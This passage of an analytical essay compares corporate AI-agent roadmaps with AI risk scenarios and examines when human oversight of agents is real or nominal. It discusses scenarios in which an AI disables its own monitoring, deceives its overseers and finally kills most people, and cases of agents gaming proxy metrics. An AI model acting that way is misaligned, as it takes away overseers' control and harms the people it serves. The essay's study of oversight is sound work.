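By mid-2028 the AI still has to ask permission for major decisions, but people almost always agree. It has also disabled the system that was supposed to monitor it. The economy grows extremely fast, and many people are happy to give up their jobs. The American and Chinese AI systems then agree on a joint successor. In 2030 this successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

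In a second ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down instead. OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers, finally shuts Agent-4 down, and then builds a less capable system whose reasoning people can read. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending to show a more hopeful outcome, so it is weaker evidence of what they expect. Still, two committee members in *AI 2027* could change the future by changing their votes, which is a large difference from Critch's stories, where it hardly matters who makes a decision.

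That may be partly because one company is so far ahead. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later wrote a version called *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, because several laboratories were close together by early 2026.

### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that when they published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027, the year in the title, the most likely single year for AI to reach general human ability. Their median estimates, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening, were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035.

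The AI Futures Project first pushed its forecasts back. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

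In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues return to the scenario's dates. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

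Their main reason is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

The estimate is rough, since METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's own models put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November below 4%. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a forecast that moves by years in both directions within twelve months is weak evidence for any particular year. It is better evidence that the laboratory part of the scenario is on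 a plausible course.

### The stages side by side

The table matches the five roadmaps and the four scenarios to six stages. Quotations in the second column are from the roadmaps.

| Stage | Roadmaps | Production web | What failure looks like | Gradual disempowerment | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Microsoft's "author" and "editor"; OpenAI's "Chatbots" | Software advises managers or helps engineers write code | Not described | Algorithms recommend products | AI follows specific instructions, 2024 |
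| Delegated tasks | Microsoft's "director"; McKinsey's "intern"; OpenAI's "Agents" | Software directs staff or projects | AI pursues measurable goals for companies and governments | Companies let AI choose staff, suppliers and investments | Agents run errands and change code, 2025–26 |
| Agents running processes | Microsoft's "orchestrator"; McKinsey's "above the loop"; Gartner's "guides"; Masad's "self-driving"; OpenAI's "Organizations" | Machines replace the workers | Automated companies and public agencies | AI makes a growing share of business decisions | AI does the laboratory's research, 2027; other companies follow |
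| Automated firms dealing with each other | Gartner's "programmable economy" | A network of companies that needs no outside supplies | In outline only | Most economic activity serves AI | Not in this form: AI plans the factories centrally, 2028 |
| Human direction in name only | None | Boards can't tell whom the companies serve | Leaders keep only "nominal authority" | People are well off but direct little | AI disables its monitoring, 2028; managers keep up a "charade", 2029 |
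| People no longer needed | None | Companies use up what people need to live | People lose all control; Christiano leaves their fate open | People can't afford necessities | AI kills nearly everyone, 2030 |

The scenarios match corporate practice most closely on delegated tasks. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues described programmers giving instructions to coding agents in chat software, and by 2026 Replit's staff were doing so. Replit automated engineering first and then sales and support, which resembles the version of the production web that starts with engineers. Some chief executives told Gartner they would use AI to remove middle managers, which is closer to the version that starts with management. If Critch is right about competition, where automation starts won't matter much in the end.

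Some of the causes also match. McKinsey warns that too much oversight would slow agents to human speed, and the companies in Critch's production web abandon their banks because the banks work at human speed. Both expect human checks to slow work down and companies to want fewer of them. McKinsey leaves each company to decide how much oversight to keep, but in the production web, a company that keeps more loses business to less cautious competitors.

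Other matches are only in wording. Microsoft's roadmap and *AI 2027* both describe agents that check in with people "as needed". Microsoft expects this in its final phase, when agents run entire processes. *AI 2027* uses the phrase in its opening scene, about an assistant that asks before it buys a burrito.

Gartner's "programmable economy" also partly matches Critch's production web. A printer that orders its own ink buys from another machine, but only because somebody wants to print something. Critch claims that companies in the production web could keep trading even when nobody wants anything from them. Growth in automatic purchasing is therefore weak evidence for Critch's claim. Much stronger evidence would be a rise in companies that sell almost nothing to people, directly or through other companies.

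### Where the roadmaps stop

No roadmap includes a stage at which people direct companies in name only, partly because no vendor would sell one and partly because a company can enter this stage without doing anything new. Its managers may not notice the change, since they could hold the same meetings and look at the same dashboards as before, but they could no longer change what happens if they wanted to. To a visitor, the company might look the same as one at the end of McKinsey's roadmap.

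The scenarios in this row differ more than the table shows. In Critch's scenario, boards lose track because deals happen too fast and leave few records. In Christiano's, investors still own their shares, but advisers persuade them that their money is having effects it isn't. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, AI systems make most of the spending decisions, so people's own choices count for less. An AI system sets out to deceive the people in charge only in *AI 2027* and the second part of Christiano's post.

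AI systems that always did what their owners asked would remove the main cause of the disaster in *AI 2027*, but they would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if AI systems obey.

The last chance to change course may also come early. In the comments on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah guessed that it would come while AI systems were still replacing individual people inside institutions. He thought it would probably be too late once they were replacing whole institutions. Clarke replied that institutions made of AI systems might be structured very differently from human ones, because a "CEO" could copy itself to do an intern's job, and that they might be hard for people to understand. If Shah is right, the most important rows are those for the stages that the roadmaps recommend.

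### The laboratory's different route

*AI 2027* fits the table less well than the other scenarios because its crucial events happen inside one laboratory. In October 2027, when the committee votes on Agent-4, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment is still within its usual range. Most ordinary companies would be in the second or third row, while OpenBrain's staff can barely follow what their AI systems are doing.

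Most of the economy automates only afterwards, with a far more capable AI system in charge. An insurer following Microsoft's roadmap would never finish it in the way Microsoft describes. It might still be deciding which claims agents could settle when Agent-5 made the plan obsolete. The insurer's choices about oversight would have almost no effect on the outcome. In this respect, *AI 2027* is a competing forecast to the roadmaps, whereas Critch's story could continue them.

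Of the five roadmaps, OpenAI's comes closest to this order of events. It places "Innovators", which help invent things, before "Organizations", and in *AI 2027* AI masters research before it runs the economy. The other four roadmaps have no separate stage for invention, possibly because OpenAI builds AI models, while most of the others advise or equip companies that use them.

Christiano wrote that if AI improved fast enough, the problems he described would be basically the same but would occur within an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Whether ordinary companies have much influence on the outcome may therefore depend on how fast AI improves.

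### Whether the early rows are the same events

In the first three rows of the table, the roadmaps and risk scenarios seem to describe the same events, though nobody has yet settled whether they do. A Microsoft strategist and Critch could both say they had expected an insurer whose AI agents handle most claims, but they would disagree about what came next and whether to welcome it. The match is plausible, but the scenarios contain little detail for a roadmap to contradict. Critch covers these stages in a few sentences, and Kulveit and colleagues describe no particular company.

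Evidence that cautious companies keep their customers for many years could refute the thesis. Critch's production web depends from the start on these companies losing business, because otherwise nothing forces the rest of the economy to follow. The roadmaps warn of such losses too, but their early stages could still come true without them, since a company can profit from agents even if its slower rivals do well.

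Gartner expects employees to become "guides" of the machines, which would require training. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in human skills once they foresee automation. A study could compare what companies spend on training junior staff before and after they adopt agents. A lasting rise would suggest that the roadmaps and gradual disempowerment describe different changes even at this early stage. A fall would fit gradual disempowerment better, though companies might also cut training because of a recession.

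*AI 2027* can be tested by whether leading AI laboratories or ordinary companies change first. If AI takes over research at a leading laboratory while many ordinary companies have still automated only specific tasks, the stages in the early rows will have happened separately at the laboratory and at ordinary companies, for different reasons. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies that this could become clear before the end of 2027.

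## When human oversight is real and when it is only nominal

Because a company can slip into human direction in name only without any visible change, it helps to have conditions that someone can test. Suppose an agent decides on refunds for a shop, and the shop has made one employee its supervisor. Her oversight is real if five things are true:

- She learns what matters. If the agent starts refusing refunds to customers who have a right to them, the refusals show up in something she reads.
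- She learns it in time for the shop to put things right.
- She understands refunds well enough to tell a wrong refusal from a correct one.
- She can overrule the agent, and her manager won't punish her for slowing it down.
- She sometimes does overrule it.

The last condition needs some care, because a supervisor may never overrule an agent simply because the agent is very good. The shop can check by planting ten wrong refusals in her queue. Her oversight is real if she stops eight of them and close to nominal if she stops only one. Nominal oversight means that she has formal authority but lacks the information, time, skill or freedom to change what happens. Most supervisors probably fall between these extremes.

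### Responsibility without control

Laws and company policies often name the person responsible for an automated system, but that person may not control it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Their taking the blame protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. If the refund supervisor has three seconds for each case, nobody could do her job, but the shop might still dismiss her if a regulator fines it for wrongful refusals.

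Roadmaps can unintentionally create positions in which human oversight is only nominal. McKinsey advises that in workflows led by people, whoever deploys the agents should own the output and be accountable for it. This rule is useful because otherwise everyone may assume that somebody else is checking, but it doesn't give the accountable person more time or knowledge to check the output.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a fairer basis for responsibility. They argue that people who set an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. By that reasoning, the manager who chose the refund agent and set its limits should have more to answer for than an employee who clicks "approve" all day.

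### Who decides when to check in

In the last phase of Microsoft's roadmap, agents check in with people "as needed", and the agent usually decides when that is. This can work fairly well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent that asks only when it is unsure gives people no warning when it is confident but wrong.

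Critch imagined a board that itself chooses to stop meeting with its automated chief executive. Christiano had asked him why a chief executive that was aligned with its company wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong. Critch replied that the two would meet regularly at first, and the board's comments would keep the chief executive's decisions closer to what the board wanted. Later the board, worried about faster rivals, would come to see the meetings as slow and bureaucratic and tell the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board would tell it to go ahead.

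Microsoft's agents judge case by case whether a person needs to know something, while the board in Critch's scenario decides in advance that it mostly doesn't need to know. The chief executive still obeys the board, and the board could still call a meeting whenever it liked, but it no longer gets the information it would need to decide when to call one.

Christiano's question still has some force, because an AI system can write a clear summary in seconds and most of the delay comes from waiting for an answer. A board could ask for reports on everything but require its consent only for irreversible decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly recommends tighter control over an agent that trades shares or deletes a database than over one that drafts emails. Critch's board could probably have kept that much control with little delay, although its members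 would still have had to read the reports.

### What one reviewer can check

Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes a day and needs five minutes for each decision, so she can review 96. If agents make 200 decisions a day, she covers 48% of them. If they make 10,000, she covers less than 1%, and the company would need 105 reviewers to cover them all. She is as careful as before and has the same authority, but if 50 of the 10,000 decisions are seriously wrong and she picks her 96 at random, she will come across a serious mistake only about once every two days.

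McKinsey describes teams of two to five people supervising 50 to 100 agents, or 10 to 50 agents per person. In an eight-hour day, a person can spend between 10 and 48 minutes on each agent, enough to review roughly two to ten decisions at five minutes each. An agent that signs up new customers might make hundreds of decisions a day. McKinsey's figure is decent evidence that companies find such teams workable, but the firm doesn't say how many mistakes the teams miss.

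Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can direct effectively the "span of control". Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to AI agents and say it is crucial to find out how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number will depend on the task, since a company can tolerate more missed mistakes in product descriptions than in loan contracts.

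The number of decisions can also be a misleading measure of an overseer's workload. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, three engineers directed coding agents that completed about 1,500 changes to a program in five months, or 3.5 changes per engineer per day. That allows over two hours for each change, but by then the program had about a million lines of code, so the average change must have added several hundred lines. Reading that much unfamiliar code closely, several times a day, would leave little time for anything else.

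Many companies will respond by having people review only exceptions. Suppose the system flags 76 of the 10,000 decisions, including 40 of the 50 serious mistakes. The reviewer can read all 76 and could stop 40 mistakes a day instead of one every two days. This restores most of her influence, provided the system flags the right cases.

The other ten mistakes are among decisions that nobody reads. The reviewer has time for 20 spot checks a day, so she would find one of the ten only about every 50 working days. Spot checks are better for detecting a large rise in missed mistakes. If the flagging broke down and the system began to miss 500 mistakes a day, she would find about one a day and could report that something had changed.

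A company can also have a second AI system check all 10,000 decisions, as McKinsey suggests with its "critic" agents. This restores full coverage, but it depends on the AI systems having different weaknesses and not misleading their reviewers. If two checkers each miss one mistake in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one mistake in a hundred gets past both, but if they tend to miss the same mistakes, the rate could be close to one in ten.

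Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain of agents, each agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can pass through the whole chain. They recommend that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person, which would use up some of the time the company had hoped to save.

### What people do with approval requests

These calculations assume that the reviewer pays attention. Some of the best evidence on whether people do comes from the many programmers who have supervised coding agents.

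At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when the agent needs them.

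This is encouraging for the roadmaps, which need a person above the loop to work this way. However, the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. If those users give the agent longer tasks, they could interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but others had nothing to do with mistakes, such as when the user had enough help to continue alone.

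Anthropic also studied agents that its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. This pattern seems to conflict with the roadmaps' expectation that people will concentrate on critical decisions, although complex tasks aren't always critical. However, only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. All of these figures are approximate, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and often couldn't see whether a person reviewed the results later.

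People may also check an agent's finished work but not the actions it took to produce it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent might delete data or read a file of passwords while it writes a program, and the finished code would show no sign of it.

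Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness might not make people more careful, or people who use agents heavily might see more problems. The developers volunteered for the survey and described their own habits, so the 61% may not apply to developers in general. The survey does show that someone can inspect a product carefully without overseeing how an agent made it.

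Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the request on the tester's screen changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas an AI system that checks commands blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

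This experiment is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes. It also suggests that a person adds little as a backup to an AI check. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the AI check missed. If either the tester or the AI check could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the AI check alone.

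The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have guessed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It ran the study while deciding whether to make the AI check standard, and it says that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more changes. But it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, which would make little sense if it expected every reviewer to do as badly as the testers.

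More encouragingly, the same article reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because most individual actions are harmless, but they are consistent with people thinking about a few large choices and clicking through many small ones. A company that wanted real oversight could ask its supervisors to approve fewer, larger decisions.

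### Supervision as a job

Most employees are not programmers, and many will supervise AI because their employer has reorganized their work. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, mainly by interviewing managers, technical leaders and workers. They found that work was shifting from carrying out tasks to supervising them, as the roadmaps predict. For instance, some customer service staff now oversee a bot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves.

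Supervising a machine can be a good job or a bad one. Nuclear power station operators have interesting, well-paid work, while people who monitor automated factory equipment often earn less, and those jobs are harder to fill. Armstrong and Shah found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. Some tools let people manage with less expertise, while others required as much as before or more. They conclude that employers have a great deal of choice, which is evidence that supervision need not decline into clicking "approve".

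Interviews can show how jobs have changed, but not how many mistakes the new supervisors catch. The companies were also at an early stage, when most supervisors had presumably learned the work by doing it, and later supervisors may not have. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that long periods of automation may erode the skills that supervision requires. For example, a supervisor who used to handle refunds herself knows what a fair decision looks like, but a successor hired after the agent took over may know only what the agent usually decides.

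### Good results and what they leave out

Replit nearly tripled its output per engineer without more incidents, which is some of the best evidence for the roadmaps. Masad reports that review times also stayed flat. Total output rose even faster because the team grew. *The autonomous company*, an article on a software vendor's blog, says Replit shipped 5.8 times as many lines of code. If incidents really stayed flat, incidents per line fell by more than 80%. A company whose oversight had collapsed would be unlikely to get that result, at least for faults that show up quickly.

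Replit hasn't shown that its staff still understand the code. Its figure for review time seems to measure how long a change waits for approval, and that wait can be short because the reviewer understood the change or only skimmed it. It would help to know how often reviewers ask for corrections now compared with a year ago. Six months is also too short for some faults to appear, such as a security hole that no attacker has found yet.

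The AI system that assesses the risk of each change may be partly responsible for the product working. Customers get a working product either way, but the system's role matters for oversight because the staff might not be able to take over if it began to fail.

At another software company, Honeycomb, incidents rose roughly in proportion to the number of code changes. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that changes on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write most of its new code. Honeycomb now tries to make each failure easy to contain and no longer aims to keep the number of incidents flat. The two companies may count incidents differently, and both chose to publish their results, so neither is necessarily typical. But Honeycomb's experience shows that a company can't assume incidents will stay flat as it makes more changes.

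Honeycomb's approach suits software, where engineers can often reverse a bad change within minutes. A hospital couldn't reverse a wrong dose of medicine in the same way.

### A company whose people keep only the legal duties

Most companies that use agents still have managers who could step in. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers what happens when owners no longer need those managers. The legal scholar Frank Fagan starts from the premise that corporate law lets owners hand control to managers because managers can respond to events that nobody foresaw. When software can work out the right decision, that flexibility is worth less, and owners can give the work to a machine. Fagan thinks machines could even do the big-picture monitoring. The remaining manager would be less like a director, who makes business decisions, and more like a trustee, who protects property.

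Fagan notes that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because some changes still can't be foreseen. But one startup announced a plan that came close to doing so. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported in July that Skyfall AI would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million. Skyfall's AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. The goal was to double revenue within six months. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) added that the AI would gradually reduce human involvement.

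Under that plan, the people would have met few of the conditions for real oversight. Whoever filed the taxes would learn how much the business had earned, but only after the year ended and without seeing how it made the money. If the AI raised revenue by making subscriptions hard to cancel, the tax return would show the higher revenue but not the reason for it. The person who signed the return would be responsible for its accuracy but would have little chance to stop the practice.

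The owners would keep one important power, the ability to close or sell the business. That power is real when a business is worth less than $1 million and few people depend on it. The owners of a company that supplied a city's electricity could hardly use that power, so they would need a way to correct individual decisions.

By November 9, 2026, Skyfall's AI system, Steve, was running three businesses the company had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another was still 3% below its level at purchase. The 127.7% increase is impressive, but revenue at small companies can swing widely, and less than four months had passed since Skyfall announced the plan.

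Skyfall AI's description of people's role has also changed. In its November announcement, the company says a human owner still sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions. That is much more than signing documents and filing taxes, and it is close to what Microsoft and Replit propose. Skyfall may have found that the businesses needed a person, or expected customers to want one. Revenue figures don't measure how real the owner's role is. Skyfall could provide better evidence by publishing how often the owner has rejected Steve's decisions.

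### Setting limits in advance

A supporter of the roadmaps could object that most of this evidence is about people checking actions one by one. Under the roadmaps, people would instead oversee agents by setting their goals and limits in advance.

Baum and colleagues describe how a person could oversee an agent without approving its every action. Before the agent starts, the person gives it rules, values and conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises the instructions. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, which runs to dozens of messages an hour. She would save little time if she approved every reply, but she can tell the agent what is confidential and which kinds of messages it must always pass on to her.

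Baum and colleagues draw on an old model of supervision from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervisor's job into planning the work, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. They put more weight on planning and learning because monitoring gets harder as machines become more autonomous. Managers supervise skilled employees in much the same way, but employees pick up unwritten expectations from their colleagues, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so people have to spell out much more.

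The 39% rejection rate suggests that people think harder about plans than about single actions. Developers also want similar controls. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, observable work, or reversible actions.

A company can test whether its limits work. Baum and colleagues use the idea of tracking, which means a system would act differently if people's reasons were different. Suppose the shop lowers the amount its agent may refund on its own from $200 to $50. If the agent then starts passing $80 refunds to the supervisor, it is tracking the limit.

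Broader aims are harder to test than specific rules. A self-driving car might brake and give way perfectly but ignore its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A refund agent could follow every rule while discouraging customers from asking for refunds.

Limits on single actions can also fail to prevent harm that builds up. An agent allowed to raise a price by at most 1% a week can still raise it by 68% in a year. Someone has to notice the total and add another limit, so limits set in advance provide real oversight only if people keep inspecting the results. They may discover a mistake too late to stop it but early enough to prevent it from being repeated. That is acceptable for refunds, but people would still have to give approval before the agent does anything that can't be reversed.

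Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people will have only an illusion of control. Critch's board, for example, tells its chief executive in advance to move faster, and the chief executive obeys. But the board mistakenly stops checking the results, so it doesn't find out that the instruction needs to change.

Regulators will have to decide whether oversight in advance is enough. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems, and Baum and colleagues say their approach is arguably in line with it. If regulators agree, a company might try to comply by writing a long list of limits and never looking at it again. An inspector could ask when the company last changed the limits and what it had learned that prompted the change.

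## What a company run by AI ends up aiming at

An agent that stays within its limits still has a goal, and its owner usually has to state that goal in a form that someone can check. A shop that wants satisfied customers might tell its refund agent to close as many complaints as possible. The number of closed complaints is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what they really want. The agent can close many complaints by solving customers' problems, but it can also close them by wearing customers down until they stop writing.

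The goals companies have given AI agents so far are often proxies. Replit suggested winning ten paying customers, and Skyfall wanted its AI to double revenue. Companies run by people chase such numbers too, so anyone who argues that AI makes these goals dangerous has to explain what changes when an AI pursues them.

### Why AI might make proxies worse

Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that AI mainly helps with goals whose results people can measure quickly. Some ways of raising a measure don't achieve the goal it stands for, and AI finds more of them because it searches through many more options. For profit, his examples include capturing regulators and theft. People can correct the measures for a while, but he expects the corrections to become too complex for them to work out.

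AI does best at goals it can measure. Whether that leads to harm depends on the measure. A chess program that maximizes wins does no harm, because winning is all anyone wants from it.

The claim that people will lose the ability to correct the measures is much less certain, and Christiano offers little evidence for it. In the comments on his post, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones, and would largely undo harms such as the manipulation of social media users. Corrections could then keep pace with abuses, if people could tell which of the new systems were better. Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that his median expectation was for people to align AI systems well enough to avoid catastrophe. His post describes how things would probably go wrong if they didn't.

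### Ten units of effort

Suppose a home-care company has ten units of effort a day to divide between making more visits, which it counts, and giving clients more attention, which it doesn't. If *m* units go to visits and *u* to attention, the value to clients is √m + √u, but the company's score is only √m. The square roots mean that each extra unit does less good than the one before, as when a lonely client gains more from the first conversation of the week than from the tenth.

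| Visits (m) | Attention (u) | Score (√m) | Value to clients (√m + √u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Clients get the most value, 4.47, when the ten units of effort are split evenly between visits and attention. Shifting to seven units of visits and three of attention raises the score by 18% and lowers that value by only 2%, so a company that optimizes only weakly for this proxy does little harm. Most of the damage comes from moving the last unit from attention to visits, which raises the score by another 5% but removes 21% of the value clients were still getting.

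Human managers rarely raise the score to its maximum. They don't know exactly what raises it, and some carers will stay for a chat whatever the schedule says. An AI system that plans every route and every minute could reach the maximum, which requires leaving carers no time to give clients attention.

The company might not notice the problem in time. If it had started at 2 and 8, the early push for more visits would have both raised the score and helped clients, giving managers good reason to trust the score. Clients would be worse off than at the start only once more than eight units went into visits.

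### When the result holds

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a general model of this problem by the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, many features of the world matter, resources are limited, and the proxy leaves out some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because moving any resources still going to an omitted feature to one the proxy includes would raise the proxy.

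Neth, a philosopher, accepts the proof but disputes what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude from it. They add a mathematical condition meant to guarantee that true value eventually falls. Neth objects that the guarantee holds only if the neglected features can sink low enough, and they may not be able to. The condition also excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

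He proposes a simpler condition. Maximizing a proxy will leave people worse off than they are today if some unmeasured feature is now above its minimum and every situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The home-care company meets this condition at its even split, because its clients can never get more than 3.16 without attention.

A badly run company may not meet it. If the company wasted six of its ten units and split the other four evenly, clients would get only 2.83, whereas pursuing visits alone would give them 3.16. The companies that vendors sell to presumably include many wasteful ones, and for them an AI system with a crude target could be an improvement.

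The result also depends on the two qualities being poor substitutes for each other. If the value to clients were m + u, every split would give them 10, and neglecting attention would not hurt them.

The fixed budget may be the most important assumption for the future. Suppose AI doubles the company's effort to 20 units and puts all of it into visits. Clients then get √20, or 4.47, the same as they got before from the even split. If AI more than doubles the effort, they are better off than before even though they get no attention. This fits Christiano's expectation that people will get richer for a while, and it would make the loss hard to see. Clients would have got 6.32 from an even split of the 20 units, but nobody would have experienced that.

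Growth protects people less if a company can actively harm them as well as neglect them. In the example, attention can't fall below zero, but a real company can also deceive its clients, for instance by billing them for visits that never took place.

These results concern the long run, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon a proxy turns harmful. He considers several remedies. A company could keep changing its proxy, but to choose the right one each time it would have to measure the very things it couldn't measure before. It could use several proxies at once, which helps, though all of them may omit the same thing. Or it could stop optimizing for the proxy as soon as things get worse, which requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. Neth finds this remedy fairly plausible, but he warns that harm may appear late or have other causes. A home-care company,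 for example, might hear from unhappy families only months after its carers stopped talking to clients.

### Shops that were bad at making money

Several companies have let AI systems run shops, and these experiments offer some evidence of what agents do when given a target such as profit. Many of the failures are due to incompetence and should be distinguished from cases where an agent succeeds at the wrong goal. One way to tell them apart is to consider a more capable agent, which would make fewer incompetent mistakes but might pursue a wrong goal even more effectively.

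In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's instructions were to "generate profits" (quoted in Willison's blog post, also called *Project Vend*). It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before it made an offer. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the offers became realistic.

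Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to stop the shopkeeper from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anyone who watched only the discount figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved, though there is no sign that the chief executive was trying to make that figure look good.

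Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. The shopkeeper was rather good at pleasing whoever wrote to it, even though it was bad at the goal in its instructions. This counts against the idea that an AI system will pursue profit ruthlessly just because its owner asks it to. It also supports the broader worry that an AI-run company may pursue aims its owner didn't choose, since this company's actual aim came partly from the model's training.

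Other mistakes came from not knowing the law, and a better-informed model would have avoided them. The shopkeeper and its chief executive were ready to agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar pair of agents in its newsroom. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters were trying to trick the agents, so this was more a test of how easily people could manipulate them than of their business sense.

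Andon Labs, the AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on these shops, has since opened larger ones. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm whose AI manager had a budget of $21,000. In about a month, the café sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent over $16,000. The AI manager arranged the electricity, permits and hiring well, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, which made it forget earlier orders. Some of the spending went on setup costs, so the first month may make the business look worse than it is.

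The AI manager of Andon Labs' store in San Francisco was also forgetful. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. Neither business is yet good enough at making money to show what it would sacrifice to make more.

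### Agents that were good at it

Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. It is told that only its year-end bank balance will count. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, finished with an average of $15,515, and the leading models' results have been rising by roughly $800 to $1,000 a month.

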